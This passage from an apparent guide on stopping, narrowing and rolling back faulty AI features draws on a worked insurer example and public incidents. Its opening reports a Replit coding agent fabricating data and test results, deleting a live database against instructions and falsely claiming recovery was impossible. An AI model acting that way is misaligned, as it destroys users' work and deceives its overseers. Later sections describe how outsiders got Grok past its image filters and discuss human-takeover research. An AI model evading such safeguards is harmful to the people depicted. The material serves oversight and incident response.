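An agent's early errors can also help an operator decide whether to stop it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit made up data and test results, then deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat such errors as warnings that should make a supervisor reconsider how much to leave to the agent. An agent works from a record of its own previous steps, so a false statement in that record can lead to another mistake.

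Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

current error rate = baseline rate + what each past error still adds.

The addition shrinks over time after the error. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error at first adds half an error an hour to the expected rate. Immediately after two errors in quick succession, the expected rate is two an hour. If no more errors occur, it falls back towards one.

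Yan and colleagues used two sets of records to test whether past errors help predict new ones. The first contained 163 sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. In one session, an agent tried to open a file at the wrong location after its own search had found the right one, and later reported that a piece of setup was missing after looking at a file that contained it. The researchers fitted one model that used the history of errors and one that did not, then compared them on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors. The model with the history better predicted both the timing and the type of errors. It also did better on the second set, which had 950 runs and 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. The improvements were modest, but their 90 percent intervals excluded zero in both sets. The true uncertainty is greater than those intervals suggest, because the labels in the first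 set were provisional and the researchers had tried other versions of the analysis before choosing this one.

In the rest of their work, Yan and colleagues simulate a controller that repeatedly chooses how urgently to move a project from an AI agent to a person or back. The person costs more but can check the work, which they assume makes errors less likely to lead to others. Each handover incurs a fee. They trained the controller by trial and error and scored it on the quality of the project minus all the costs and risks, so a higher score is better. When the AI agent started in charge, the controller scored −93.6, against −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When a person started in charge, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for leaving the person in charge throughout. A controller without a record of when the errors had occurred scored −97.2 when a person started in charge, which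 was worse than never handing over.

The costs had a large effect on the controller's choices. When the agent started in charge, people controlled the project 46 percent of the time under the standard settings. This fell to 1 percent when errors were half as contagious and rose to 74 percent when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the cost of using people from 75 to 125 percent of the standard cut their share from 76 to 14 percent. A higher fee for each handover made the controller stay longer with whoever had started. An operator that finds switching expensive can leave a bad system on for too long and then keep it off for too long.

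None of this shows how well human supervisors would do, because Yan and colleagues wrote the effects of supervision into the simulation. They also assume that the supervisor sees every error when it happens, whereas the insurer may not hear of a wrongful refusal until a month later. They acknowledge that delays would let errors accumulate before a takeover and might make it worth keeping a person in charge for longer. The method is also meant for gradual changes of control, not emergency stops.

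Another difference is that the model treats a quiet period as a reason to give the AI system more freedom, because the influence of old errors fades. That suits an agent that has become confused during one task. A faulty version of a claims system also produces clusters of errors, but they share a cause, and the error rate will stay high until somebody removes it. If the insurer has a quiet day after a bad update, the most likely explanation is luck or delayed complaints.

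### What an interruption costs

Researchers have measured the effects of losing an AI system mostly by studying bans and outages, which affect many people at a time they did not choose. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for about four weeks from 1 April 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. The study covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

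The ban had no clear overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italian programmers' output. They resolved fewer reported problems, and the chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that they struggled to correct, but could not rule out that it had simply distracted them.

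The 2024 paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which people may still be tempted to cite when arguing against a stop. The earlier version reported that output fell by around 50 percent for two business days, but that figure covered only new software releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation.

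Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months among 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent. They argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software takes shape over repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. That could explain why the two studies' overall results differ, but the findings on novices are harder to reconcile. Novices had the largest productivity gains from ChatGPT in this study but produced more without it in the other. Both studies probably understate the harm of losing all AI help, since programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and many people in Italy looked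 for ways around the block.

More recently, Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. It was at 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day, which suggests that much of the work was delayed rather than lost. Programs already in use kept making ordinary trades at close to the normal rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were much rarer during outages, but Wu could not establish that the outages were the reason. The blockchain does not record who uses AI tools, so the link to them is inferred from the timing.

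*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent lower than average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to Lee's article *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) puts the fall in volume among small private investors at 5.6 percent. Fewer trades don't necessarily harm anyone, so these figures are better evidence of how many people rely on ChatGPT than of how much an outage harms them.

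Averages this size can hide a bad week for individuals. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to do without language models for four working days. Participants put off or abandoned tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long things would take. One worked overtime or rearranged her schedule. Some also said that they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Because the participants were ten volunteers who knew when the experiment would end, the study helps to identify the kinds of problems that losing access can cause, but not how large they are.

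People may adapt to losing an AI tool if they have had time to learn from it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems 5,172 customer support agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Wu notes that agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

The insurer should be careful about using any of these percentages. In nearly all the studies, AI helped a person who could still do the job without it, only more slowly. The insurer's system makes the decisions itself, so when it stops, 9,000 claims a day have nobody to decide them. The cost of stopping it would be much closer to that of a closed office than to that of a 6 percent loss of productivity.

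### Users who do not want the feature to stop

Withdrawing an AI feature or model can distress the people who use it. In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research finding that some users experienced the change as the death of their companion. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers.

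Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X that used that hashtag. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent described an attachment to it as a friend or companion. One user who ran a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest, so they show why people were upset but not how many were.

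OpenAI gave more notice the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had earlier restored the model partly because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that by the time of the announcement only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, and they protested again. Of 500 million users, 0.1 percent would be half a million people. Users also complained about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorts about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme, has a separate category for notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether a replacement was ready.

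These were planned retirements, and an operator facing an urgent fault cannot give two weeks' notice. It can still tell people what is happening, let them save their work and offer an alternative. It is harder to decide how much weight to give their protests. OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o for excessive flattery a few months before, and some users may have loved the model for related reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern of its own. The distress is real either way and should count among the harms of switching the feature off, but it is poor evidence that the feature was harmless.

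### When the replacement is worse on average

The stopping rule is hard to apply when the AI system, even with its fault, does better than whatever would replace it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. If that is right, Waymo's cars have 18 crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Only an enormous fault would justify replacing all of the cars with human drivers, which would add 82 such crashes over that distance.

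California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless restricted Waymo's driverless cars on freeways in November 2026, after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Earlier corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo replied that the latest case, in which three cars entered a closed section of road, had involved no collisions or injuries.

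The department's restriction is defensible even if Waymo's averages are accurate. Those averages cover all the company's driving without a person at the wheel, on city streets as well as freeways, so they do not show how its cars compare with human drivers beside a freeway work crew. Passengers could also still ride in Waymo's cars on ordinary streets rather than switch to human drivers, so the restriction gave up only part of the service and its benefits.

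The same reasoning applies to the insurer. So far, most of the harm from turning its AI system off has come from delay. Suppose instead that the insurer could find enough people to decide every claim, but they got 3 percent wrong. The faulty AI system gets 2 percent wrong, and all 90 of its extra errors fall on 300 storm claims from one region.

| What the insurer does | Wrong decisions on the 300 storm claims | Wrong decisions on the other 8,700 | Total |
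|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system running | 93 | 87 | 180 |
| Gives all 9,000 claims to people | 9 | 261 | 270 |
| Gives only the storm claims to people | 9 | 87 | 96 |

A full suspension would raise the number of errors by half. Leaving the system running because it makes fewer errors than people on average would mean wrongly deciding nearly a third of the storm claims. Handing only the storm claims to people avoids both problems, but gives each of the 25 reviewers 12 more claims a day.

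The objection to relying on averages is also a moral one. A surgeon whose patients survive more often than most would still have to answer for repeatedly leaving instruments inside them. On this view, an operator that knows of a specific fault and can prevent it is responsible for each new case, even if its results elsewhere are good. It also matters who gets hurt, because a passenger chooses a driverless taxi and benefits from it, while a road worker does neither. Each failed correction is also a reason to doubt the operator's assurance that the next one will work.

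This argument is strong when the operator can separate the faulty use from the rest, since it can then remove the known danger and keep most of the benefit. It is weaker when the operator can only stop everything or nothing. If Waymo could not keep its cars off freeways without shutting down completely, and its claimed figures were accurate, a full stop would lead to more injuries than it prevented. The people injured would be harder to identify than the road workers, but their injuries should count just as much. An operator in that position should still have to show that no narrower stop is possible, because it has an interest in claiming so.

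### Who should decide, and the pressure to wait

The person deciding whether to stop a feature often sees the cost of stopping more clearly than the harm of continuing. The operator bears most of that cost immediately, while much of the harm falls on customers and may go unnoticed for months. Suppose that, of the $500,000 a day that the insurer's fault costs, the company itself pays only $80,000, in complaints handling and compensation. If it considers only its own money, it will not spend $100,000 a day to save $80,000, even when it is certain that the fault is real. A fault that makes the system refuse valid claims may even improve the monthly figures, because the insurer pays out less.

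OpenAI had a similar problem. It trained the update partly on users' approval, then released it partly because users in the A/B test approved of it. If a measure improves as the product gets worse, a company relying on it will see reason to wait at every stage. Companies can also face outside pressure to wait when many other products depend on a model, as O'Brien and colleagues feared.

The insurer can reduce this pressure by setting the threshold before launch and counting customers' losses in full. Someone such as the claims manager on duty, who understands claims and whose pay does not depend on how many the system processes, should then make the decision on the day. It also helps if the manager can stop the system alone but needs a director's written reasons to keep it running above the threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts likewise makes pausing the default.

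A manager who gets the blame for every missed fault but none for needless delays will make the opposite error and stop the feature too often, so customers will wait longer for their money. The fairest way to judge a decision is by whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, even if the alarm later proves false. To do that, the insurer needs a record of each warning, who acted on it or overruled it, and whether the fault was real. After a few dozen entries, it can replace the guess that testers are right one time in four with a figure from its own records.

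## Choosing how much to switch off

An operator acting on a fault can usually choose from several measures, from filtering out a few requests to withdrawing the whole product. A narrow measure leaves more of the feature for people who use it harmlessly, but it is more likely to miss some of the harm. Since 2024, Google, Apple, xAI, Grammarly, TikTok and Meta have all had to make this choice in public. xAI and Grammarly soon had to take broader measures than they first chose.

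### From a filter to a withdrawal

| Measure | How fast it works | What it leaves exposed | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block some inputs or outputs | Minutes to hours, if a filter exists | Reworded requests and other routes to the model | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Limit users or regions | Minutes to hours | Anyone whom the remaining users can harm | The whole feature, for everyone excluded |
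| Remove one capability | Seconds with its own flag, days without | The same fault in other capabilities | All harmless uses of that capability |
| Use an older or more cautious model | Minutes to a day, if a tested one is ready | Faults that both models share | Recent improvements, and perhaps more refusals |
| Require human approval | As soon as reviewers are free | Mistakes that reviewers approve | Delay |
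| Switch the feature off | Seconds on the operator's computers, weeks on customers' devices | Other features that use the same model | Every use of the feature |
| Withdraw the product | Days or longer | Copies that people already have, and rival products | Everything the product did, including the parts that worked |

A filter can check a request before it reaches the model, or check the answer before it reaches the user. Checking answers also catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. An extra instruction in the system prompt, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-4o before rolling it back, is quicker to add but relies on the faulty model to follow it. Either way, somebody has to keep updating the block as users find wordings that get past it. xAI's chatbot Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but for most of that year its safety team reportedly had two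 or three people (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

Restricting who can use a feature helps when the harm depends on who is using it. A hospital could take a diagnostic tool away from patients, who might misread its answers, and leave it with doctors. Restricting access helps much less when users harm other people with the feature, because the remaining users can do that just as easily.

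An operator can use an older model only for risky requests. The insurer's faulty version makes its extra mistakes on storm claims from the north, which number 300 a day, so the insurer could send those claims to the previous version and keep the other 8,700 on the current one. As with a full rollback, its reviewers would have no extra work.

With human approval, the AI system keeps working, but its decisions take effect only after a person agrees. The insurer could require approval only for refusals, so that customers with accepted claims were still paid at once, but reviewers would then catch no wrongful payments. If the system refused one claim in ten, reviewers would have 900 more claims a day, and each would handle 76 instead of 40.

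How quickly a company can switch a feature off completely depends on where the software runs. Google and Meta can remove a feature from their own computers within minutes. Apple's summaries of phone notifications are harder to stop because, as the programmer Simon Willison understands it, a small model on the phone writes them. When Apple suspended some of those summaries in January 2025, it sent the change first to developers testing its next software update and planned to release it to everyone else later.

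Withdrawing a product may also send its users elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a website for pornographic deepfakes, closed in spring 2025. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared activity on the anonymous forum 4chan with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise. Posts in a section where people mostly ask for sexual fakes of real people rose well above the estimate. The evidence is weak because chance would produce a result this strong about one time in ten, and because the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images at about the same time. It is still a reason not to assume that a withdrawal prevents harm every time it ends a use of the product.

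### How the first choices turned out

| Case | First measure | What stayed available | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Paused all images of people | Other images | Yes, for about six months |
| Apple, January 2025 | Stopped summaries for news and entertainment apps | Summaries for other apps | No sign that it failed |
| Gemma, October 2025 | Removed the model from one website | Access through an interface, and downloads | The fault remained in every copy |
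| Grok, January 2026 | Limited image replies on X to paying users | Image editing by other routes | No |
| Grammarly, March 2026 | Let writers opt out | The feature, for all other names | No, a full stop followed |
| TikTok, May 2026 | Limited video summaries to identifying products | Product suggestions | No sign that it failed |
| Instagram, July 2026 | Removed the tagging of public accounts | The image model | No sign that it failed |
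| Google Earth, July 2026 | Removed the whole image tool | The ordinary satellite map | Yes |

Apple's summaries had put false news under the BBC's name. Straight Arrow's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* describes one with the false news that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Another named the winner of the world darts championship before the competition began. Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, but Silicon Republic reported that they continued for other apps, where users could turn them off. Apple also added a warning that the remaining summaries could contain errors.

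Apple suspended only news summaries, although the same model could just as easily misread a message from a friend. A wrong summary of a message usually misleads one person, who can open the original, while a false headline can mislead a great many people in the name of a publisher that never wrote it. Apple could also identify news summaries without judging whether any of them was true, because the phone identifies the app that sent each notification. The BBC, which had complained, welcomed the pause, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. The pause also removed all the accurate news summaries.

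TikTok could not separate good summaries from bad as easily. It had been testing AI descriptions of videos on some users in the United States and the Philippines. One described the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a collection of blueberries, and another described two ballroom dancers as a person hitting their head with a rubber chicken. Other descriptions were accurate, according to Ada Derana's *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026), which reprints a BBC report. To block only the bad ones, TikTok would have needed a reliable description of each video to check them against, which is what the feature was meant to produce. TikTok instead gave the feature the easier task of suggesting products similar to those in a video. The model may still make mistakes, but misidentifying a product is less insulting than misdescribing a person.

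On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image model, Muse Image, and let people tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness into a picture. Critics said Meta should have asked people first instead of making them opt out, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported. Meta ended the feature three days later, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. It removed only the tagging and kept Muse Image in its AI app, Instagram Stories and WhatsApp, as PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* explains. The restriction was narrowly targeted, but because the tool accepts photographs, a user could presumably still misuse a stranger's likeness by saving their picture and uploading it.

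### What a narrow measure misses

Grok answers users in public on the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. Grok also has its own website and app. From late December 2025, large numbers of X users asked it to alter photographs of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The limit did not apply to X's separate button for editing images, or to Grok's website and app.

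On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

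That is a fall from 82 to 67 percent. If the two sets of prompts were equally demanding, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten, so the second test is weak evidence that xAI had improved anything in between. The restrictions did have some effect, because Grok's public account no longer produced the images in such large numbers, but they limited public display of the images more than their creation.

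On 19 January, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that users could get around the limits on X by going to Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The group also examined 2,000 conversations and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This finding is less useful for judging the block, which covered real people and not adult content in general.

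Regulators differed in how much proof they wanted. The Philippines and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok, restored access in the week after AI Forensics' check and before Reuters' second test. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January that was still open in early December. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, could investigate X, but a gap in the law prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate service. It still persuaded xAI to restrict that service. In October 2026, Ofcom had yet to reach a decision on X.

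A Dutch court set the strictest standard. Offlimits, an organisation that fights online abuse, applied for an urgent order on 19 February, according to the District Court of Amsterdam (2026). xAI said it had put strong safeguards in place by then. But PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* reports that on 9 March Offlimits used a prompt in Dutch to make Grok turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video. The court had to decide whether xAI had made it impossible to generate such images, and it found that doubt remained, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*.

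On 26 March the court ordered xAI to stop generating undressed images of people who live in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could use it to do this. xAI faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Restricting only Dutch users would not satisfy the order, because somebody in Canada can upload a picture of a woman in Utrecht. Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives, so Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI may not offer the undressing function anywhere.

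A single successful test shows that a block can fail but not how often it does, and no filter on a general image tool is likely to make any kind of image impossible to produce. Taken literally, the court's standard leaves xAI little choice but to stop Grok from editing any photographs of real people, which would also end harmless uses such as repairing a scratched family portrait. The standard is easier to defend for this harm than for most because each failure has a victim who cannot take the picture back.

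xAI could also have done far better without going that far. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused. Many of the prompts stated outright that the person had not agreed, which makes them the easiest cases to recognise. A user who lies about consent, or doesn't mention it, is harder to stop because the answer is not in the photograph.

Grammarly, a writing assistant, also tried a narrow fix for missing consent. Its Expert Review feature, launched in August 2025, offered AI-written feedback under the names of real writers and scholars who had not given permission. When they complained, the company let them opt out. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) points out that this could not help writers who were dead or had never heard of the feature. On 11 March 2026 the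 company switched the whole feature off. Its chief executive said that very few people had used it, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. He had an interest in playing down the feature's use, but if he was right, users lost almost nothing when it was switched off, and the company had no good reason to try the opt-out first.

Google made Gemma, a small model meant for developers, harder to access without fixing its fault. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that the model invented news stories about her. On 31 October 2025, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, but developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, as VentureBeat's *Developers beware* reports. They could also still download it, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI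 Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

This was a sensible limit if the harm came from members of the public treating a developers' tool as a source of facts. But it gave the senator little protection, since any app built on Gemma could produce the same stories. Users in an undated forum thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, later reported that the model had disappeared from the API too. The newer Gemma 4 still worked, so the removal looks more like a routine retirement than a second response to her complaint.

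### What a broad measure takes away

In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players or someone walking a dog. But it also showed a range when the request called for a particular kind of person or historical setting, and some of the results were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) reports in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

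The pause blocked harmless requests, such as pictures of people walking dogs, along with those that produced historical mistakes. Google could have blocked only requests that mentioned history or ethnicity, but it would have struggled to list them all, and a filter that refused to show particular groups would have repeated the second fault. A broad pause was therefore reasonable for the first few days.

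A pause on all images of people is harder to justify when it lasts six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced that these images would return, first for paying customers and in English. Google excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, according to its *New in Gemini*. Non-paying users still could not make images of people in October, as PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported. Even subscribers could not make a picture of a family with young children, although such pictures had nothing to do with the original fault. The loss was bearable mainly because people could use other image generators.

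Google had a stronger case for switching off its whole Google Earth image tool. The tool, launched on 30 July 2026, added AI-generated scenes to real satellite pictures. Henk van Ess, a researcher who verifies online images, asked it for a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza. It refused none of these requests, although Google said it blocked harmful topics. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes how NPR reporters easily made a picture of the US Capitol under flood water. Google removed the tool the day after the launch.

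Its other safeguard was a watermark. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) quotes a computer scientist who notes that software can detect the mark but people cannot see it. Someone viewing a screenshot would therefore have no warning. A visible label might have helped, though users can crop one out.

The stop also ended useful work, such as showing how a planned building would look or reconstructing a historical site, though the tool was only a day old, so few people can have come to depend on it. The stop did not end fake satellite pictures. Early in the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media had already carried false images of damage to a US base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth pictures and Google's AI. Removing the tool made such fakes slower to produce and kept them out of a service that investigators use to check whether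 pictures are real.

### Balancing the two errors

The insurer can quantify both kinds of mistake. As before, its AI system gets 1 percent of ordinary claims and 31 percent of the 300 northern storm claims wrong, while people get 3 percent of either kind wrong. Suppose a filter for the word "storm" finds 200 of the 300, missing those where customers wrote "gale" or "roof came off", and also picks up 50 claims unrelated to the fault. The insurer could instead hand over to people every home insurance claim from the north, or every home claim in the country.

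| What the insurer gives to people | Claims moved | Northern storm claims missed | Wrong decisions in total | Claims per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 180 | 40 |
| Claims with the word "storm" | 250 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| All northern home claims | 600 | 0 | 102 | 64 |
| All home claims | 3,000 | 0 | 150 | 160 |
| All claims | 9,000 | 0 | 270 | 400 |

The word filter is too narrow, because the system still decides 100 storm claims and gets 31 of them wrong. Moving all northern home claims to human reviewers covers those 100 and adds only a few human mistakes on the 300 ordinary claims that move with them. Any wider measure gives worse results. The wide measures also look better in the table than they should, because the figures are calculated as if a reviewer with 400 claims a day were as accurate as one with 40.

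If the insurer suspects that the fault has spread to home claims elsewhere, widening the measure may still be right. Moving those 2,400 claims to people adds 48 mistakes if the system is handling them properly, but prevents 42 overall if the fault is causing another 90 among them. The insurer should therefore move them only if it thinks the chance that the fault has spread is above 53 percent, and the delay from moving them raises that threshold further. If it has no idea where the fault lies, it may do better to start wide and narrow the measure as it learns more, since a backlog does the least harm in the first days.

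### A test for scope

A narrow measure is worth trying only if the operator can reliably recognise the harmful cases. This is easiest when those cases share a fact that the system already records, such as the app that sent a notification, the use of a tag or the region on a claim form. It is much harder to do reliably when the harm depends on whether somebody consented, what a user intends to do with a picture, or whether a summary is true. The operator can then remove the capability, as Meta did, or use it for something less dangerous, as TikTok did.

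Someone outside the team should then try to reproduce the harm, because the people who built a block tend to test the wordings they already had in mind. It took outsiders to try Grok's website, a request for video and a prompt in Dutch. The tester should also try ordinary requests, because a filter that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones.

A few dozen attempts can show that a block has failed, but not that it works. If none of n attempts produces the harm, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If Grok had refused all 55 of Reuters' first prompts, up to about 5 percent of such requests might still have succeeded. On a service that receives 10,000 of them a day, that could mean up to about 500 images a day. A clean result on 55 claims would be more reassuring for the insurer, because 5 percent of its 300 daily storm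 claims is only 15, and it can pay those customers later. It could test the block by asking its complaints staff to reword 55 old storm claims and submit them. If the AI system decides even a few of them, the insurer should give up the word filter and hand all northern home claims back to people.

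## Carrying out a rollback

While people handle the northern home claims, each of the insurer's reviewers has 64 claims a day instead of 40, so the arrangement can only be temporary. If the previous version of the claims system handled storm claims properly, the insurer can restore it and return the reviewers to their normal load. The insurer has to restore every part of that version, in an order that doesn't spread the fault or destroy the evidence of it.

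### The parts of a version

An operator can change what text an AI model receives, and what happens to its answers, without changing its weights, which are what people usually mean by a version of the model.

| Part | What it does | How it could keep the storm fault alive after the old weights return |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text the model receives into an answer | Only by still being the faulty ones on some machine |
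| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A new instruction to be strict about storm damage still applies |
| Retrieval index | Lets the system look up documents | The old model reads a wrong summary of the storm policy |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model act, within limits | The old model can now refuse claims that it once had to pass to a reviewer |
| Filters and thresholds | Block some inputs and outputs, and set how sure the system must be | A lower threshold lets doubtful refusals through |
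| Serving software | Runs the model and manages its memory | It cuts long claims short, before the weather report |
| Caches | Store results to save repeating work | They repeat the faulty version's answers |
| Stored user memory | Keeps notes about a customer between conversations | A note from the faulty version calls the customer unreliable |

If a new instruction caused the fault, restoring only last month's weights may not fix it. It also creates an untested system that combines old weights with new instructions. Eight parts that each have an old and a new version allow 256 combinations, and the insurer has run only two of them on real claims. The insurer should record which parts belong together, give each complete set one version number, and roll back the whole set.

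For stored memory, however, the insurer should keep the current copy and remove only the notes that the faulty version wrote, because restoring last month's copy would lose everything customers have told it since. It should handle the claims records the same way.

Sometimes the problem is in the model's weights. Giga's *stop thinking out loud* (2026) describes an AI assistant that began including its private reasoning in its replies in about one conversation in a hundred, after the company moved some services to a new model, GLM-5.2. Giga's engineers changed the prompt, which fixed the cases they had seen, but new ones kept appearing until the engineers trained a small set of additional weights.

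An unannounced change to a rented model may be a change in how the provider runs it. Cloudflare's August 2026 post *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company compresses the weights and working memory of models it hosts. Cloudflare found no loss of accuracy, but changes like these would still matter to a customer trying to work out why a model behaves differently from last month, because the model's name stays the same.

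### The order of the work

A rollback can overwrite the evidence of a fault, so the insurer should save that evidence first. For each claim, it needs the text the model received, the documents it looked up, its answer, the time and the version number. It also needs a working copy of the faulty version on a machine that cannot decide real claims. Engineers will use that copy to find the cause, and the insurer will use the records to identify customers whose claims the system wrongly refused. The law may also limit what an operator can alter while an authority is investigating. If people are in danger, the insurer should suspend the feature first and save the evidence afterwards.

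The insurer should then stop further releases. Some companies use software that automatically installs the newest approved version, and that software could undo the rollback. Changes to other parts of the system have to wait too, because if somebody updates the retrieval index on the afternoon of the rollback, the insurer won't know whether the update or the rollback changed the error rate.

Before the old version decides any real claims, the insurer has to confirm that it lacks the fault. One day's claims are easily enough for this test. The reviewers have been deciding the northern storm claims, so after one day there are 300 recent cases with human answers to compare against. The faulty version's decisions would differ from the reviewers' on nearly 100 of them, while a sound version's would differ on about 12, mostly because the reviewers themselves get 3 percent wrong.

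The old version must also work with current data. If the insurer has been running it on copies of each day's claims, the insurer should already know whether it can read the new claim form. An outdated payment limit in the old instructions is harder to spot because the answers look normal, so somebody who knows the current policies should read those instructions.

The insurer can then move claims to the old version in steps. While staff are still deciding the northern home claims, a gradual change adds almost no errors. If staff were not handling those claims, the fault would cause nearly four extra wrong decisions an hour. Giving the old version a tenth of the claims for the first hour, half for the second and all of them after that would then add about five wrong decisions compared with an immediate switch. But if the old version misread the new form and got every claim wrong, and staff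 needed an hour to notice, an immediate switch would produce 375 wrong decisions in that hour and a gradual one 38. The gradual change therefore reduces the expected number of errors if the chance of such a failure is above about 1.5 percent. OpenAI accepted a similar delay when it took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o.

Next, the insurer should hold any refusal letters waiting to go out and empty the caches. Even after a faultless rollback, the system can give wrong answers if it takes its reply to a common question, such as whether a policy covers wind damage, from a cache that the faulty version filled. The insurer should preferably empty the caches a few at a time. Emptying them all at once makes the system redo all the work together, which can overload it, much as Google's restarting programs overloaded their database in June 2025.

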